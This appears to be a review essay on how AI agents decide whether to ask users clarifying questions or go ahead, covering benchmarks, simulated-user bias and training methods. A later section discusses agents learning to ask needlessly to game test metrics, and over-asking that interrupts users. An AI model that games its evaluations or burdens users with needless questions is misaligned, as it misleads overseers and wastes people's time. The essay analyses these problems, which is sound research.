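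Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two teams should get a report or which of four formats the team wants, and all eight combinations are equally likely. Its best guess has a 12.5% chance of being right. Asking about the format raises that to 50%, a gain of 37.5 percentage points, while asking about the team raises it only to 25%, a gain of 12.5 points. The agent should therefore ask about the format first. Asking about the team next would add another 50 points, taking the agent from 50% to certainty.

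Suri and colleagues subtract from this value a penalty that grows each time the agent asks about the same parameter again. The agent stops asking when the value of the best remaining question is too low relative to the agent's confidence in its best call. In their tests, this agent covered 7–39% more of the ambiguous tasks than strong baselines and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

The rule helps an agent pick good questions and avoid repeating them, but it is a poor guide to whether to interrupt someone. It puts no penalty on the first question about any parameter, however busy the user is, and it treats emailing the wrong team as no worse than saving a file in the wrong format. It also treats the options for an unstated parameter as equally likely, so it would put the same value on asking about the format even if 95% of users wanted a PDF. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues)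 fills the first two gaps by adding a penalty for each question and accounting for the stakes of the task. Its agent asks only if the value of the best question exceeds the penalty, which is the same rule as in the example that used minutes.

### The case for going ahead

An agent can often redo its work in minutes, and a user may find it easier to correct a draft than to answer a question about something that doesn't exist yet, so acting can be another way to find out what the user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and being corrected. The paper tests it on ambiguous questions, first with the conversation ending at the agent's answer and then with a simulated user who can correct that answer. With a small Llama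 model, REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell when the user could correct it, while every other method's total rose.

Agents can find much of what a request leaves out by reading the files and data they already have access to. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90% of the benign MCP-Atlas variants without asking anything, and users will soon stop using an agent that asks them what is in its own folder. In REVOIR's household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who avoids dairy, an agent that weighed whether each question was worth asking did about as well as one that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions.

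The 3 minutes in the example may also be far too low. Studies of office work cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that people need time to recover from a badly timed interruption, and that the timing affects how well they do their task. Users lose even more time if they hand an agent a two-hour job and go to a meeting, and the agent stops after five minutes to ask about a file name. They come back to a question instead of finished work.

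### The case for asking first

Being able to redo work easily helps only if the user notices the mistake. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), which compares real conversations with simulated ones, reports that real users pushed back only 12.2% of the time when an assistant had wrongly endorsed something. Those were ordinary chats, and someone who has requested a report will probably read it more carefully. But a user who gets a correct-looking report based on the wrong quarter has no better reason to object than those users did.

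Some facts can't be found by searching, however capable the agent is. In Ask2Decide, a person playing the operator knows facts that are missing from the records, such as that a vehicle has to be back by 10:00 today. The four models tested gave an impossible first plan on 5–28% of the tasks when they had all the facts, and on 58–98% when they had to ask for them. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest rate when asking was required. Most of the failures came from facts the agents hadn't found out rather than from poor planning.

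A wrong guess also does more damage as work builds on it. In a two-hour job, a question in the first minute takes a few minutes of the user's time, while a wrong assumption at that point can waste the whole two hours, plus the time the user spends working out what went wrong. Some actions, such as sending the page on individual pay, can't be undone at all.

Whether an agent should ask or go ahead depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo, whether the user would notice it, whether the agent could look the detail up, and whether anyone is there to answer. An agent editing code under version control while the developer watches can reasonably go ahead, but it should usually ask before emailing the whole company. The hard cases are long jobs that run unattended, where both a wrong guess and an unanswered question can waste hours.

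*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to act and when to ask. It uses pairs of requests from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark in which some tasks appear twice, once with all the details and once with one removed. BFCL's official scoring ignores the turn where the model should ask, so a model gets no credit for asking. Liu and Han instead scored whether the model went ahead with the complete request and held back on the incomplete one. Under this scoring, a model that always acts or always asks gets 50%.

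GPT-5.4 did best of seven models, with 80.7%. It went ahead on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. It ranks sixth on the same tasks by the official score.

### When clarification makes results worse

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking can do harm beyond the time it takes, which this way of weighing costs leaves out. The study took tasks that at least two of three mid-range models could solve and introduced one of four faults into the instructions: an unclear intention, a false premise, a missing or altered parameter, or ambiguous wording. Seven models then attempted the faulty tasks with and without the option of asking a simulated user questions.

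On operating system and database tasks, asking helped every model with every kind of fault. The table shows the gains averaged over the seven models.

| Fault in the instruction | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|
| Parameter | 19.8 points |
| Wording | 14.8 points |
| Intention | 8.9 points |
| Premise | 8.4 points |

Asking helps most when a parameter is missing, perhaps because the answer is short and definite. A false premise is harder to ask about, since the agent first has to notice that something it was told is wrong. GPT-5.2's contribution to these averages is unreliable because the paper reports two different scores for it without questions (50.0% and 26.0% for unclear intentions).

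On tasks that used outside services through APIs, letting agents ask questions lowered scores, by an average of 25.1 points for ambiguous wording. Bao and colleagues call this the "Clarification Paradox" and attribute it to two kinds of error. Once agents could message the user, they more often broke the strict format that tool calls require, even for tools they had used correctly before. They also mistook technical errors from a service for unclear instructions and gave up instead of retrying.

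Both habits look like problems with how these models handled an extra kind of action, and have little to do with the user's answers. A better harness might fix them. There was also less to recover, because ambiguous wording had lowered scores on API tasks by only about an eighth, compared with almost half on the operating-system and database tasks. Three of the seven models did slightly better with the ambiguous wording than with the original instruction. If the agent can already work out what the user meant, the option to ask brings little benefit and adds a new way to fail.

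Success also depended on the simulated user's personality, which Bao and colleagues varied among five types. Agents succeeded 70% of the time with the spontaneous user, who decides quickly, and 57% with the avoidant one, who is reluctant to give details. For Llama 4, the gap was more than 26 percentage points.

### Real users leave more out

All these recovery figures depend on a language model playing the user. LHAW's simulated user has the exact text that was deleted and always answers immediately. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al.) has the full issue, and AM-Bench's estimate assumes that one answer restores everything.

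In Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, and a default language model played the same role. Both had the missing facts and were supposed to answer only questions about a specific object. The planning agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could revise its plan up to twice if the operator rejected it.

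People and the default simulator differed most clearly in how they replied to a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% for the simulator. Some of the 43% may come from the study's rule against volunteering facts, which people might have followed more strictly than the simulator, but the habit is also familiar outside the study.

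This bias makes recovery from a wrong guess look easier than it is, because the simulator supplies the right answer unprompted each time it rejects a guess. The bias also weakens the case for acting first and waiting for a correction. It had only a small effect on the final plans in Ask2Decide, which were impossible in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the simulator, a difference that could be chance.

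The difference was reversed for first plans, which were impossible in 48.5% of the runs with the simulator and only 32.9% of the sessions with people. The agent apparently learned more from people than from the simulator before its first plan, possibly because people gave slightly more facts per reply (1.36 against 1.24). A benchmark that uses a default simulator could therefore understate what an agent learns from its first questions and overstate how well it recovers afterwards.

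The 43% shouldn't be subtracted from LHAW's gains, because it is about replies to finished plans, and LHAW's agents asked direct questions. A real user would still probably have helped Claude Opus 4.5 less than the simulated one did, because people forget details, answer an hour late, or answer only one of three questions in a message. The 31-point gain is best read as close to the most these questions could have recovered.

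Studies of customer-service agents mostly find the same bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in tau-bench with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and gave their information up front, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike as simulators.

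*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) also compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the results were more mixed. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people on moderately difficult tasks, but less often on hard ones. Success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user, nearly a third of Claude Opus 4.5's gain from asking in LHAW.

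Giving information up front also hides needs that users discover only along the way, like those in the chat logs. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person setting up a voice assistant who asks for a female voice and accepts a Colombian one. The person asks for a Mexican voice and faster speech only after having problems with the Colombian voice. When the simulated user replays the same session, it requests the later choice straight away.

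Tang and colleagues used their sessions to build a more realistic simulator called CalOp, which withholds the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to a wrong plan. They ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks with CalOp and with the default simulator. With CalOp, more of the final plans were optimal (20 against 17), but more were also impossible (4 against 3). These differences are small, and each task was run only once. Giving the agent all the facts in the first message made a much larger difference. The first plan was then impossible on only one or two of the 24 tasks, compared with 14 with the default simulator and 16 with CalOp.

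## Can agents be taught or set up to ask at the right time?

Users rarely put everything an agent needs in their first message, so developers try to make agents better at asking for what is missing. They can rewrite the agent's instructions, use a separate agent to find missing information, test questions before the user sees them, or train the model. Each approach has improved at least one measure of asking. It is less certain that the agents also avoid asking when a request is complete, because several of the evaluations include no complete requests.

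### Stronger instructions

Trinh and colleagues ran HIL-BENCH tasks in everyday coding harnesses. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity have a tool for asking the user questions, but agents hardly used it with the default settings. Some harnesses strongly discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. These restrictions suit HIL-BENCH poorly because most of its gaps appear only after work has begun.

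The team then wrote a guide on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt, and added its own ask tool next to the built-in one. Agents used the added tool much more effectively than the built-in one, perhaps because the harness's restrictions didn't apply to it. Pass@3 rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

The prompt wording that worked best for Codex required it to ask questions or fail the task, and forbade it from using hints in the code to settle open points. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. At the default rate, it had little chance of filling every gap in a task.

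The same wording raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9 questions and took its pass@3 to 12%. The ban on inferring answers helped Claude Code more, improving its pass@3 by 22%. That must be a relative gain, since Claude Code's best score was 15%, so it amounts to at most about 3 points. The ban alone did not help Codex. Trinh and colleagues also found that instructions that work very well in one harness can lower scores in another, so a company that changes harness may have to tune its instructions again.

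The ban suits HIL-BENCH because the benchmark was designed so that the code doesn't contain the answers. In an ordinary project, it would make an agent ask about conventions it could find in another file. The 53% result is good evidence that Codex can ask enough when pushed, but weak evidence that it can judge when to ask. It is also far below the 80–90% that agents reach with full information.

### Rating the request before each step

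An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because forty shirts match the request, or because the user never gave a size. It should look more closely at the options in the first case and ask the user in the second, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses two scores. The prompt tells the agent to rate how incomplete the request is before each action: 0 if it is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if the rating is 0.5 or higher. Otherwise, it acts and rates its confidence in the action.

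Matsnev tested five models on a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks. The F1 scores measure whether the agent asked on the right tasks, not whether it asked the right questions. The method's average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks, 36% higher than the better of two prompts that use a single confidence score, and 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

An agent that asked on every task would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. That is about as good as the method's household F1 and much better than its shopping F1. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because an agent that always asks gets only 50%. Averaged over the five models, the method correctly chose whether to ask on about 68% of the household tasks and 49% of the shopping tasks.

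The extra rating may also distract the agent from the task. Across all models and benchmarks, agents with a single confidence score completed 28.6% of tasks and agents with both scores completed 27.0%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev calls this effect "capability dilution" and found runs in which the agent debated at length whether the request was complete and then barely considered its action.

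### A separate agent that looks for gaps

One way to avoid that distraction is to have one agent work while another watches for missing information. Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tests this on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. The main agent explores and edits the code, while an "intent agent" reads the record of its work for signs that a detail is missing. The table's main result, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, comes from the paper's abstract. The other figures come from Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the paper's June revision.

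| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Vague issue, one agent that works and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Vague issue, separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the separate agent, Claude recovered nearly all of the performance it had lost. It asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, about three on each. It solved 76.9% of the others, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of those same issues, so not asking made almost no difference there. The overall scores imply that the agent that couldn't ask solved only about 44% of the issues where Claude asked, compared with 66% for Claude. Claude therefore asked mostly on the issues where it needed to.

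All the issues in the test were underspecified, including those Claude didn't ask about, which Vaughan describes as already clear. Claude must have worked out the missing details in those issues or done without them. It may also have remembered some fixes.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, reached the same 69.4% but asked far more questions, with questions on 87% of the issues and an average of 8.7. A separate agent evidently doesn't make every model ask sparingly.

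Questions also came earlier with the separate agent. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the work, when the code could already depend on a wrong guess. With the separate agent, 41.8% came early and 43.4% in the middle. This pattern makes sense if many gaps only become visible once the agent has read some code.

### Testing whether the answer matters

*CONTRA* checks whether the answer to a question would change the result, by writing programs for different answers and running them. Suppose a user wants a function that returns the three highest scores in a list, and doesn't say whether tied scores count separately. CONTRA works as follows:

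1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. Here the answers are "count ties separately" and "count ties once".
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and those that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it must cite the relevant text.
3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An answer's output on an input counts only if at least two of its three programs agree, which limits the effect of a bug in one program.
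4. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on any input. For the scores 9, 9, 8 and 7, one answer gives 9, 9, 8 and the other gives 9, 8, 7, so the question stays.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and after each reply decides whether any of the others still need asking.

A question about whether to sort the list or loop through it would not survive, because both programs would return the same scores.

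ClarifyCodeBench, the test set, has 419 incomplete programming problems and 80 complete ones, along with the questions an agent should ask. The table shows averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ClarifyGPT, an older method, asks for clarification when several programs written from the same request behave differently, so a bug in one of them can also trigger a question.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
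|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that lets the agent ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Ask or Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Edwards and Schuster's method barely beat the plain prompt here, a much weaker result than on SWE-bench. These problems are short and leave a second agent little work history to watch, so the method may still be the better choice for long tasks in a large codebase.

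CONTRA found twice as many of the needed questions as the plain prompt, but the finished programs were only slightly better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of the programs for incomplete problems passed the tests, compared with 56.1% for the plain prompt. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. Strong models probably guess many of these details correctly, and a question that only confirms a correct guess doesn't improve the program. CONTRA also missed 62% of the needed questions.

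The method takes a lot of computation because it writes and runs many programs before asking anything. A lighter version tests only the questions the agent is about to ask, which reduces the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 hardly changed for three of the four models, but it fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither version would work for a request like "Send the report to the sales team", because there is no program to run for each team the user might mean.

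The same researchers built a Claude Code plugin that holds questions until the agent finishes a change, then reviews the change and lists decisions the user may want to check. In a demonstration, the user asked for support for Brotli, a compression format, in a Python library. The change worked only with newer versions of another package, while the library still accepted older ones. The plugin's report explained this, but the agent's closing message didn't.

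On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, 116 of the 262 decisions the plugin listed were missing from the agent's own report. Listing decisions suits users who would rather correct a draft than answer questions about it. The evaluation looked only at the reports, so it is unknown whether developers catch more mistakes this way.

### Training a model on its questions

Prompts and extra agents leave the model itself unchanged. Elfeki and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks many times and adjusts towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. The model, Alibaba's open Qwen3 32B, received 0.3 for each question that found a blocker and lost 0.1 for each that found none or repeated an earlier one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found, but nothing for completing the task.

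This reward penalizes needless questions less than Ask-F1, the benchmark's own measure, does. Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks two good questions and stops earns 2 × 0.3 + 2/4 = 1.1. An agent that finds all four but also asks eight useless questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4. The first agent has the higher Ask-F1, at 67% compared with 50% for the second.

For such a task, a hit adds 0.55 to the reward (0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward) and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. That threshold is reasonable in HIL-BENCH, where one unresolved blocker fails the task, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant whose questions interrupt a busy person.

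The team trained one model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass@3 all improved. Each model also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though the gains were smaller. With 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

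Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, whatever the subject. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to keep asking narrow questions until it had found about four answers. That habit would improve its results on both kinds of task, because both contain three to five blockers and use the same simulated human, who answers only narrow questions. Giving the trained model some complete requests would help separate the explanations, because a model with good judgement would stop asking.

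In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, only to write questions. It reads a vague GitHub issue and asks its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Rewarding it for solved issues would have meant running the coding agent for every set of questions it tried, which would have taken too much compute. The team instead scored each set with four checks, applied in order. A set that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones.

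| Check | What the model could otherwise get away with |
|---|---|
| The issue doesn't already contain the answer | Asking for the exit code when the issue gives it |
| The question is specific to this issue | Asking everyone for the same version numbers |
| The user could answer it | Asking about the program's internal state |
| The detail matters for the fix | Asking about whatever people most often leave out |

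For the last check, the team removed different kinds of information from issues and measured how strongly each was linked to failure. Error messages and similar details had the strongest link, although the margins of error overlap. The team argues that the kinds of detail people omit most often aren't the ones that matter most, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind is omitted most often. Its table lists error information, at 65%, while its text gives that figure for expected behaviour.

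The test used 250 vague issues, with the same coding agent each time and GPT-5 as the simulated user.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the "could answer" check | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the "matters" check | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
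| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points lost, or 75%. It led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the more reliable result is that it did about as well while asking 41% fewer questions. Nearly all of the gain disappeared without the check on what the user could answer, apparently because useless material cluttered the coding agent's context.

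The training issues came from different projects than the test issues, so the skill carries over to unfamiliar code. But the test doesn't show whether it carries over to other kinds of work. The weights for what matters come from bug reports, so a model that helps people plan trips would need different ones.

Other teams include the value of information in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper on agents that search databases and modify orders, rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. It reports higher success with very few extra exchanges. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model in a single process to decide whether to ask and how to word the question. One example is a question about a company's tax losses that doesn't specify the year, although the table covers two years.

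### What developers tell their models to do

A developer that trains a model to ask needs a rule for when to ask. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, treats misunderstanding a request as a safety risk. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

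Together, these passages make the decision to ask depend on the consequences of a wrong guess. That is close to the rule of weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking, but "as appropriate" sets no threshold for when to ask. Anthropic likewise trains its models to ask about ambiguous tasks.

OpenAI's position may partly explain why its models asked so little in HIL-BENCH. Querying a database changes nothing in the real world, so a model that guesses the meaning of "quick pit stop" and runs the query is arguably doing what OpenAI's document describes. The benchmark counts that as a failure. The user would also be unhappy with a wrong count, especially if the agent didn't mention its assumption. The two documents and the benchmark disagree more about who should settle the detail than about whether it matters.

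### Learning to ask for the test's sake

If tests reward asking questions, agents may learn to ask whether or not anything is missing. To discourage this, HIL-BENCH measures precision, the share of an agent's questions that address missing information, and the training reward penalizes the model for each question that doesn't.

Every HIL-BENCH task has gaps, though, so precision can't show whether an agent simply assumes that every request has one. The most direct remedy is to mix in complete requests, as ClarifyCodeBench does. Precision also depends on which questions the simulated human accepts. An agent could raise its precision by copying the narrow style of question that the simulated human recognises, without getting better at noticing gaps.

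Using Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, *CONTRA* compares its method with two coding harnesses on that benchmark.

| System | Needed questions asked | Complete problems on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | 8.4% | 32.5% |
| CONTRA | 20.7% | 5.0% |

OpenHands interrupted users on about a third of the complete problems and asked barely more of the needed questions than Claude Code. Measuring only how often the agents asked on incomplete problems would have hidden most of the difference between them. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, was also tested on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked on 85.6% of the vague ones and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they chose correctly.

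Training on complete requests doesn't teach an agent how many questions a person will tolerate. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, and the assistant doesn't know the limit. The researchers then test the assistants with real people, who write their own requests and decide when to stop answering. If an assistant asks unnecessary questions, the user may stop answering before it asks the one that matters.
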